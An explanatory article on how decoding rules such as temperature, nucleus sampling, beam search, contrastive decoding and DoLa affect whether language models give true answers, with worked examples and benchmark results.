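# Making language models more truthful by changing how their answers are selected

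## How a model's probabilities become an answer, and where falsehood enters

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, turns those probabilities into an answer, and the same model can give a true answer under one decoding rule and a false one under another. Changing the decoding rule may therefore reduce hallucination, the usual name for a plausible but false statement presented as fact. Some methods adjust the score of each word as the model generates text. Others generate several complete answers and pick one, or withhold the answer when it looks unreliable. None of these methods changes the model, so they take fewer resources to try than further training, but they can use only the model's own probabilities and internal states.

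### From text to a next-token distribution

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may read the name DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

The computation runs in the order that Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, set out. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of further layers then rewrites these vectors one layer at a time (32 layers in the smallest model they tested). The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. After the last layer, a component called the vocabulary head converts the final hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

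$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and this repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

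A small example with invented numbers will serve throughout. A model asked for the capital of Washington State gives Seattle a probability of 0.45, Olympia (the correct answer) 0.40 and Tacoma 0.15. For simplicity, each city is a single token and there are no other candidates. These probabilities could come from logits of 1.10, 0.98 and 0, whose exponentials are about 3.00, 2.67 and 1, each divided by their sum, 6.67. Greedy decoding always returns Seattle, which is wrong. Sampling returns Olympia in 40% of runs and a wrong city in the other 60%. Raising Olympia's logit by just 0.13 would make it the most probable answer, so greedy decoding would always return it.

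The two leading cities come from an example by Chuang and colleagues, whose method compares the predictions of early and late layers. Real models seldom get questions this easy wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely get country capitals wrong because those facts appear so often in training data. Washington's capital stands in here for more obscure facts.

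How far such probabilities can be trusted also depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that roughly 70% of the answers to which they give a probability of 70% are correct. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard objective for predicting text pushes a model towards good calibration. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse calibration after it. A decoding method that works on a base model may therefore have quite different probabilities to work with in the assistant built from it.

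### What counts as a good answer

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false about the real world. A model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also score informativeness, meaning whether the answer supplies the content asked for. Their best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%.

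Faithfulness is agreement with a document the user has supplied. In an example of an unfaithful reply from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), the passage names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, and the reply dates the painting to the 17th century. A faithful answer can still be false if the document itself is mistaken. Most methods in later sections address closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) without search or documents, so truthfulness is the main concern.

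Three benchmarks recur in this research:

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, which Lin and colleagues wrote to draw out common misconceptions.
- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and a grading model marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.
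- FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, is the percentage of the separate facts in a long text, typically a biography, that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

FActScore leaves out abstentions and gives no credit for completeness, so a model can raise its score by writing less. SimpleQA had some wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicate questions, so *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions to replace it.

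### Three rates

For questions with a single right answer, every reply falls into one of three groups. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly. The abstention rate is the share on which it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sets two of the company's models side by side on SimpleQA. The last column below follows from the other figures:

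| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Correct among attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, yet it gives almost three times as many false answers. The hallucination rate alone is also misleading, because a model that declines every question scores zero. A model with a high abstention rate may be declining questions it would have got right. The three rates add up to 100%, so any two determine the third. If a new decoding method lowers the hallucination rate by ten percentage points, we need the accuracy or abstention rate to tell whether it turned wrong answers into right ones or into refusals.

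Researchers also disagree about how to count hedged answers. Wei and colleagues count a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model says it is unsure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put replies such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." in a separate category of expressed uncertainty and reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. The same reply can therefore raise the hallucination rate in one study but not in another. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The hallucination rate defined above uses the stricter count, which includes hedged wrong answers.

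### Three sources of a false answer

A model may lack the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates, so a better way of choosing among them would not have helped. The equivalent in the Washington example would be a model that treats all three cities as plausible names for a capital and has no information that favours Olympia.

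A model may also contain the fact even when the decoding rule picks something else. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) had already separated ignorance from error despite knowledge. In the Olympia example, the correct answer is a close runner-up, but it need not be. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases where a model reliably gives the right answer under one prompt but, with high certainty, a wrong one under another.

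The model may also have learned a common falsehood as the most likely continuation, which Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, a claim found in much human writing. If enough people wrote that Seattle was the capital of Washington, a model could give Seattle a probability of 0.90 and still be predicting text well.

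All three sources can produce the same one-word reply, "Seattle", so telling them apart takes further questions. Kim and colleagues repeat each failed question in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, and also vary the instructions and decoding settings. If any version produces the correct answer, they label the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they label it a confabulation. The labels become fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. Trying more versions can only move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of these questions the model cannot answer correctly under any version.

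Requiring only one success is a lenient test, though. On the typical recoverable question, the two main models answered only 17% and 13% of the paraphrases correctly. A vote over such replies would still return a wrong answer unless the wrong answers varied widely. On questions with few plausible answers, an occasional success may be luck. The test also has no separate label for learned falsehoods. It counts a misconception as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some rewording, and as a confabulation if it never does.

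Calderon and colleagues use a stricter procedure. They first give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact, and check whether it can supply the fact. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable replies are correct, either to this prompt or to a question placed after the same passage. They then ask four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and count the fact as known only if the model passes the same threshold on all four.

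### How early errors spread

Each token the decoding rule picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next distribution. After a wrong opening, the most likely continuations are the ones that fit it, including false statements that would otherwise have been improbable.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-4 doing this with arithmetic. It first answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified the answer with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of such supporting claims as wrong when given them alone. The evidence from long texts is less clear. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less often correct, but they point out that biographies also open with the facts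 that appear most often in training data, such as nationality and profession. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models and found that runs of correct or incorrect answers tended to sustain themselves. Some models also gave a fact correctly on its own but missed it in a longer reply.

### Two views of where untruth comes from

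On one view, many of a model's false answers come from failing to bring out knowledge it already has. Chuang and colleagues presented their decoding method in 2023 as a way to bring out this knowledge without documents or further training. The strongest recent support for this view comes from Calderon and colleagues, who graded more than four million replies from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the tested facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Two features of the test favour this view. The facts come from Wikipedia, which is probably in the models' training data, so the models may encode a smaller share of more obscure facts. Also, a model that fails only on the reversed form of a question is graded as not knowing the fact. Even so, the gap between what these models store and what they produce on request is too wide for grading alone to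 explain.

The rival view is that models produce falsehoods because of what training taught and rewarded. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text pushes models towards error even when the training data contain no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so developers who select models by accuracy favour those that guess. Imitative falsehoods also fit this view, and Lin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that training on objectives other than imitating web text was more promising than making models larger.

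The two accounts are compatible, since a model can store nearly everything in Wikipedia and still guess at the birthdays of private citizens. In practice they differ over which kind of error is more common on the questions people ask, and this matters because the remedies differ. Kim and colleagues found that existing mitigation methods work far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The first view would predict the larger effect on errors of recall, and the second would predict the smaller effect on missing facts. In the Washington example, someone who holds the first view would look for a signal that lifts Olympia's 0.40 above Seattle's 0.45. Someone who holds the second would ask why the model names a city at all when it gives none even a 50% chance, and would change the scoring so that training no longer favours guessing.

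## Temperature, truncation and search for the most probable text

The simplest decoding rules use only the next-token distribution. They sharpen or flatten it, cut off its least probable tokens, or search for the most probable text. People who want factual answers often minimize randomness. This helped base models considerably in 2022. In recent instruction-tuned models the effect is usually small, and reducing randomness cannot help when a false answer is already the most probable one.

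### Temperature

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable token, so a setting of 0 means greedy decoding. We can also apply temperature without logits by raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

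At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability. In the Washington example, the squares are 0.2025 for Seattle, 0.16 for Olympia and 0.0225 for Tacoma. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.385, gives the second row below.

| Temperature | Seattle | Olympia (correct) | Tacoma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
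| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces Tacoma's probability by about nine percentage points and raises Seattle's by nearly eight. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so no setting makes Olympia the most probable answer.

Low temperature can still work better across many questions. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the same three probabilities on a thousand different questions, so its leading answer is correct on 45% of them, its second on 40% and its third on 15%. Greedy decoding scores 45%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 scores 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15², or 38.5%, and a temperature of 0.5 scores about 41%. The gain shrinks as the model approaches certainty. With 99% on one answer and 1% on another, greedy decoding scores 99% and sampling at a temperature of 1 scores 98%.

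The errors that remain at temperature 0 come from the model's own ranking. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), on reducing hallucination in industrial uses, does not treat temperature as a remedy. Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but does not fix missing or wrong associations in the model's parameters.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before the random draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps many tokens when the distribution is flat and few when it is sharp. A newer rule, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's.

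With $p$ = 0.8, nucleus sampling keeps Seattle and Olympia, which have a combined probability of 0.85, and drops Tacoma. Rescaling gives Seattle 0.53 and Olympia 0.47, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 47%. With $p$ = 0.4, it keeps only Seattle, and the answer is always wrong. Truncation therefore helps when it removes false candidates and keeps the true one, but it removes candidates based only on their probability.

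A nucleus of 0.9 can also contain the right next word less than 90% of the time. *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) found this in OPT, a family of base models, using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The models were overconfident throughout, and most overconfident when their predictions seemed most certain.

### Greedy decoding against nucleus sampling in 2022

The best-known measurement of how much randomness reduces factual accuracy comes from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022). Its test, FactualityPrompts, has about 8,000 true opening sentences, such as one that lists shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer, and 8,000 false ones, such as one that recommends heavy drinking to prevent cancer. A base model continues each opening, and software excludes continuations that contain no factual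 claims to check.

The main score, named-entity error, is the share of names and similar items in the continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. It therefore counts a true name as an error if the article omits it. A second score is the share of continuations that a separate model classifies as supported by a Wikipedia sentence. Both scores correlated well with one author's fact-checking of 200 continuations (−0.77 and 0.81), but only moderately with a majority vote that included two paid annotators (−0.46 and 0.47).

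These are the results for true openings:

| Model size (parameters) | Named-entity error, nucleus 0.9 | Named-entity error, greedy | Repetition, nucleus 0.9 | Repetition, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.58% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 0.55% | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 0.24% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 0.11% | 19.4% |
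| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 0.13% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding had a lower error rate than nucleus sampling at every model size, by 12 to 15 percentage points. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding made fewer errors than a model 64 times its size with nucleus sampling. At 530 billion parameters, greedy decoding raised the share of continuations that Wikipedia supported from 11.8% to 31.9%.

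Greedy decoding also made the text more repetitive. After the lung cancer opening, the largest model gave an estimate of yearly diagnoses and then repeated it until it reached the length limit. Some of greedy decoding's advantage may come from such loops, because a text that repeats its first sentence adds no new names that could be wrong. Diversity, the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same opening, fell from 0.90 to 0.08. This drop exaggerates the repetition within each text, because greedy decoding writes the same continuation all ten times, which limits its score to about 0.1.

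Lee and colleagues also examined the errors that the 530-billion-parameter model still made under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. In some, the model mixed up related names. For example, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar fiction. In others, it made up facts, such as that an actor's father was a Lutheran minister.

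### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

Lee and colleagues then looked for a rule with the accuracy of greedy decoding and fewer loops. They reasoned that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, where almost any opening can lead to a true statement. "Samuel Witwer's father is" is not yet false, but few endings would make it true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as each sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence it uses

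$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $p$ is the starting value, $\lambda$ the rate of decay and $\omega$ a floor. With $p$ = 0.9, $\lambda$ = 0.9 and $\omega$ = 0.3, the first token comes from a nucleus of 0.9, the second from 0.81, the fifth from 0.59 and the tenth from 0.35. From the twelfth token on, the floor holds the value at 0.3. After a full stop it returns to 0.9.

With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, decay alone cut the named-entity error from 52.4% to 41.1%, but 30.7% of the text scored as repetition, almost as much as with greedy decoding. Adding the reset after each full stop lowered repetition to 10.3% and raised the error slightly, to 41.5%. Adding the floor lowered repetition further, to 7.1%, and raised the error to 42.1%. The full method thus had an error about two points higher than greedy decoding (39.9%) but removed most of the repetition. It also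 made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller fixed $p$ at the same diversity.

### How much of the improvement came from training

The paper's main result is a fall in named-entity error from 33.3% to 14.5% at 530 billion parameters. Most of that fall comes from further training on Wikipedia, in which Lee and colleagues made two changes. They put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that a sentence beginning with "He" still named its subject. They also trained the model only on the later part of each sentence, where the factual content tends to be. The table gives the named-entity errors, again for true openings.

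| Model | Nucleus 0.9 | Factual-nucleus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion, original | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| 1.3 billion, plain Wikipedia training | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| 1.3 billion, training with both changes | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| 530 billion, original | 33.3% | not reported |
| 530 billion, training with both changes | 18.3% | 14.5% |

At 530 billion parameters, training reduced the error from 33.3% to 18.3%, and the decoding rule reduced it by another 3.8 points. The two methods are easier to compare in the smaller model, where decoding alone reduced the error by 10.3 points, training alone by 20.8 and both together by 28.8, so each kept most of its benefit when combined with the other. Training helped when it tied each fact to its subject, while simply adding more Wikipedia text did not help.

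### A threshold for each token

Factual-nucleus sampling assumes that factual errors occur at the end of a sentence. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaced this assumption with a prediction for each token. The paper starts from the idea that a flat distribution can have two causes. A model that has to name a film's screenwriter may spread its probability over many names because it lacks the fact, whereas a model about to start a new sentence has many options that are mostly fine.

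To separate the two cases, they compared models of different sizes from one family. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. On average it falls as models grow, and Chang and colleagues extrapolated the curve to an imaginary model of infinite size. If the entropy would keep falling, the present model is less certain than it could be. If it would stay level, the text really is open at that point. The difference between the model's entropy and the extrapolated value is the residual entropy $d$, and the nucleus threshold is

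$$p = e^{-d/T}$$

Here $T$ is a separate setting that balances accuracy against diversity and does not rescale the logits. With $T$ = 2, a residual entropy of 0 leaves the whole vocabulary available, and a residual entropy of 1 limits the nucleus to a cumulative probability of 0.61. A model with 70 million parameters predicts $d$ from the preceding text. It is too small to store the facts, but it can learn that a name should be more predictable than the start of a clause.

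On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling gave a base model of 6.9 billion parameters better factual scores than nucleus sampling at the same diversity. Human judges rated it more factual than nucleus sampling in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, with ties in the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant. They showed a clearer preference on overall quality, favoring REAL sampling in 29.5% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 17%.

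### Why the most probable text can carry a less probable meaning

Beam search drops randomness and looks for the text with the highest total probability. At each step it extends every partial text it holds and keeps only the most probable few. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because a probable first token can lead to improbable continuations. Suppose a model opens an answer with "It" at a probability of 0.6 or "Olympia" at 0.4. The best continuation after "It" has a probability of 0.5, so that whole answer has a probability of 0.30. After "Olympia" the model stops with a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding commits to "It", while beam search with a width of two keeps both openings and returns "Olympia". As Ravfogel and colleagues note, beam search works remarkably well in machine translation but tends to produce dull or degenerate text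 elsewhere.

Even a perfect search would find only the most probable string of tokens, and one meaning can have many strings. Let the model in the Washington example answer in whole phrases, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| "Seattle" | 0.35 |
| "The capital is Olympia" | 0.28 |
| "Olympia" | 0.22 |
| "Tacoma" | 0.15 |

Both greedy decoding and beam search return "Seattle", the most probable string, but half of the model's probability is on Olympia, split between two wordings. Adding up the probabilities of strings with the same meaning would give the right answer, and the voting methods discussed later build on this idea. It also applies to measuring uncertainty, since a model may split its probability between different phrasings of the same fact. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) describes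 how Farquhar and colleagues group paraphrases before measuring a model's uncertainty.

Real models show a similar effect. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the probability per token that three small models gave to their own wrong answers and to the accepted correct answers. In most conditions the model's own wrong answer scored higher. Wrong answers picked at random scored far below the correct ones, so the probabilities did carry information about truth. Cacioli attributes the higher scores to wording, because a model's own errors use its preferred phrasing and the reference answers do not. This can explain only part of the result, because the comparison uses questions the models got wrong, where a false answer would often score higher whatever its wording.

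### Measurements on instruction-tuned models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to disagree about temperature, mostly because they test different temperature ranges and different questions. Accuracy falls most sharply at high temperatures. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on closed-book questions and saw accuracy drop for all five of their models, by more than 60% in some cases. But they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy could only stay level or fall. This excluded questions like the Washington one, where the model ranks the true answer second, so the study cannot detect cases where randomness leads the model to choose that answer.

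Cacioli did not select questions this way and still found lower accuracy at higher temperatures in every condition. The paper gives figures for only one model, a base version of Llama 3, whose accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0. In a spot check, the automatic grading failed to recognize about 30% of correct answers, so the finding that accuracy fell is more reliable than the exact percentages.

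Changing the temperature between 0 and 1, the range most people use, has much less effect than raising it above 1. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked four recent open models 1,094 closed-book questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, for which two dates are recorded. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the share of replies that gave every documented answer changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. The share that gave a wrong answer or none of the documented ones changed by at most 1.4 points, rising with temperature in three models and falling in the fourth. These changes were small even though the questions were hard enough that the models failed on 23% to 30% of them at either temperature.

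*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on forecasting questions stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6 and fell to 33% at 2.0. Agreement among its repeated answers dropped from 66% to 30% over the full range. Temperature changed which answers the model gave on a particular attempt much more than it changed how many were right. On TruthfulQA, sampling at a temperature of 0.3, a baseline in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), scored two points higher than greedy decoding, a difference of two answers on 100 questions.

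A model can lose accuracy at high temperature without hallucinating more. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 instruction-tuned models on school mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice test. Nearly all of that loss came from replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell, so the hallucination rate, by the definition used here, did not rise.

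La Rosa tried the truncation rules on four of the six fragile models, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy. At temperature 1.3, the best rule brought each model to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. In models that had held their accuracy, no rule clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not exclude a gain of up to nine.

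*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents, which measures faithfulness. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of configurations, and on the shortest documents the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about two points. In a slight majority of configurations, some higher temperature led to fewer invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. With very long documents, endless repetition was still most common at temperature 0. One small Llama model repeated itself endlessly in 14% of replies at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1.

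### Which settings users can still change

Anyone who runs an open model can set all of these values and read the full next-token distribution. Customers of the leading commercial models have lost much of this control. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic began requiring developers to set temperature or top-p, but not both. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* list temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, respectively. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one interface, ignores these settings if a developer sends them.

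Whether users can set temperature and top-p on OpenAI's reasoning models depends on whether the model can skip its intermediate reasoning. According to a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, more of these models now accept both settings when reasoning is set to "none". OpenAI offers that option for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the reseller APIYI tells developers who move to GPT-6 Astra to delete the temperature from their requests. Token probabilities have also become harder to get. GPT-5 already returned an error when users asked for them.

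Losing the temperature control probably matters little for factual accuracy, which barely changes between temperatures of 0 and 1. Losing access to token probabilities matters more, because only the provider can then apply a method that rescores individual tokens. An outside user can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

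## Comparing two predictions to find the better-supported word

Contrastive methods can rank Olympia (0.40) above Seattle (0.45), which no temperature setting can do. They compute a second, usually worse, prediction for the same position and favor the tokens whose probability rises most from the worse prediction to the better one. The second prediction may come from a smaller model, an earlier layer of the same model, a model trained to give false answers, or the same model without a supplied document. All of these versions can still favor a false word, because they measure the difference between two predictions, which can be large for a false word too.

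### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method to make text more fluent and coherent. Truthfulness was not their aim. They paired a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family, for example OPT models with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more often than large ones, so a token that the expert rates far above the amateur is less likely to be one of those failures. The score of a token $x$ is

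$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{amateur}}(x)}$$

In one of their examples, the expert assigns a lot of probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". Contrasting the two predictions puts "1961" well ahead.

On its own, this score fails in two ways. First, it can be too high for absurd tokens. In the same example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability was almost 40,000 times smaller, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. Second, the score can be too low for obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and worse continuations score higher.

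A plausibility threshold fixes both problems. The rule considers only tokens that satisfy

$$p_{\text{expert}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{expert}}(w)$$

with $\alpha$ = 0.1, the same kind of cut-off as in min-p sampling. "NetMessage" falls far below it. After "unic", no rival can have more than about 0.01, and the threshold is 0.099, so "orn" is the only candidate left and wins whatever its contrast.

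Li, Holtzman and colleagues also point out that if the amateur gives every token the same probability, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, and the method picks whatever the expert alone would have picked. A weak amateur therefore helps only if it favors some tokens over others.

### DoLa, step by step

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", takes both predictions from one model. Chuang and colleagues start from evidence that early layers mostly handle grammar and surface patterns while factual information enters later. If so, the words whose probability rises in the late layers should be the ones that depend on facts. For each new token, DoLa does the following:

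1. It applies the vocabulary head, which normally reads only the final hidden state, to the hidden states of several earlier layers. Each of these layers then has a next-token distribution of its own.
2. It measures how far each early distribution is from the final one and selects the layer that differs most.
3. It takes the logarithm of the final probability divided by the early probability, for every token that has at least 0.1 times the probability of the leading token.
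4. It lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, with a repetition penalty of 1.2, because the contrast sometimes led the model to repeat whole sentences.
5. It applies the softmax to the resulting scores.

The distance in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

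The divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. DoLa first uses a validation set to choose a block of layers for each task, such as the upper or lower half of a 32-layer model, and then searches only the even-numbered layers in that block.

Here are invented values for two candidate layers in the Washington example:

| Layer | Seattle | Olympia (correct) | Tacoma | Divergence from final |
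| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.066 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

DoLa selects layer 16. All three cities pass the threshold of 0.045. Dividing the final probabilities by those of layer 16 gives 0.75 for Seattle, 4 for Olympia and 0.5 for Tacoma. Applying a softmax to the logarithms of these ratios is the same as dividing each ratio by their sum, 5.25. Olympia comes first with a probability of 0.76, followed by Seattle with 0.14 and Tacoma with 0.10.

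If layer 16 had instead given Seattle 0.50, Olympia 0.45 and Tacoma 0.05, with the same final probabilities, the ratios would be 0.90, 0.89 and 3, and Tacoma would win with about 0.63. The contrast would select the answer to which the full model gave the lowest probability, because that probability rose most between the two layers. A stricter threshold of 0.4 would exclude Tacoma, but Seattle would then narrowly win, because Olympia's fall from 0.45 to 0.40 is a slightly larger proportional drop than Seattle's.

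How often this happens depends on what the late layers add. Chuang and colleagues looked at LLaMA-7B as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. Its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" kept changing up to the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers. In a larger test on text with labeled names, the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's was the input embedding for 76% of ordinary tokens, but for only 36% of tokens in names. This supports the idea that names need late computation, but it does not show that the late changes move predictions towards the truth. Chuang and colleagues also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training.

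### What DoLa achieved in 2023

The original tests used LLaMA base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer to the open questions from TruthfulQA was truthful and whether it was informative. The two-model contrast in the table uses LLaMA-7B as the amateur.

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
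| 7B, ordinary decoding | 30.4% | 96.3% | 26.9% | 2.9% |
| 7B, DoLa | 42.1% | 98.3% | 40.8% | 0.6% |
| 33B, ordinary decoding | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| 33B, two-model contrast | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| 33B, DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| 65B, ordinary decoding | 50.2% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| 65B, two-model contrast | 75.0% | 57.9% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 49.2% | 4.8% |

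The 7B model showed the clearest improvement, with truthfulness rising by nearly 12 points and no loss of informativeness. The model therefore replaced false answers with true ones.

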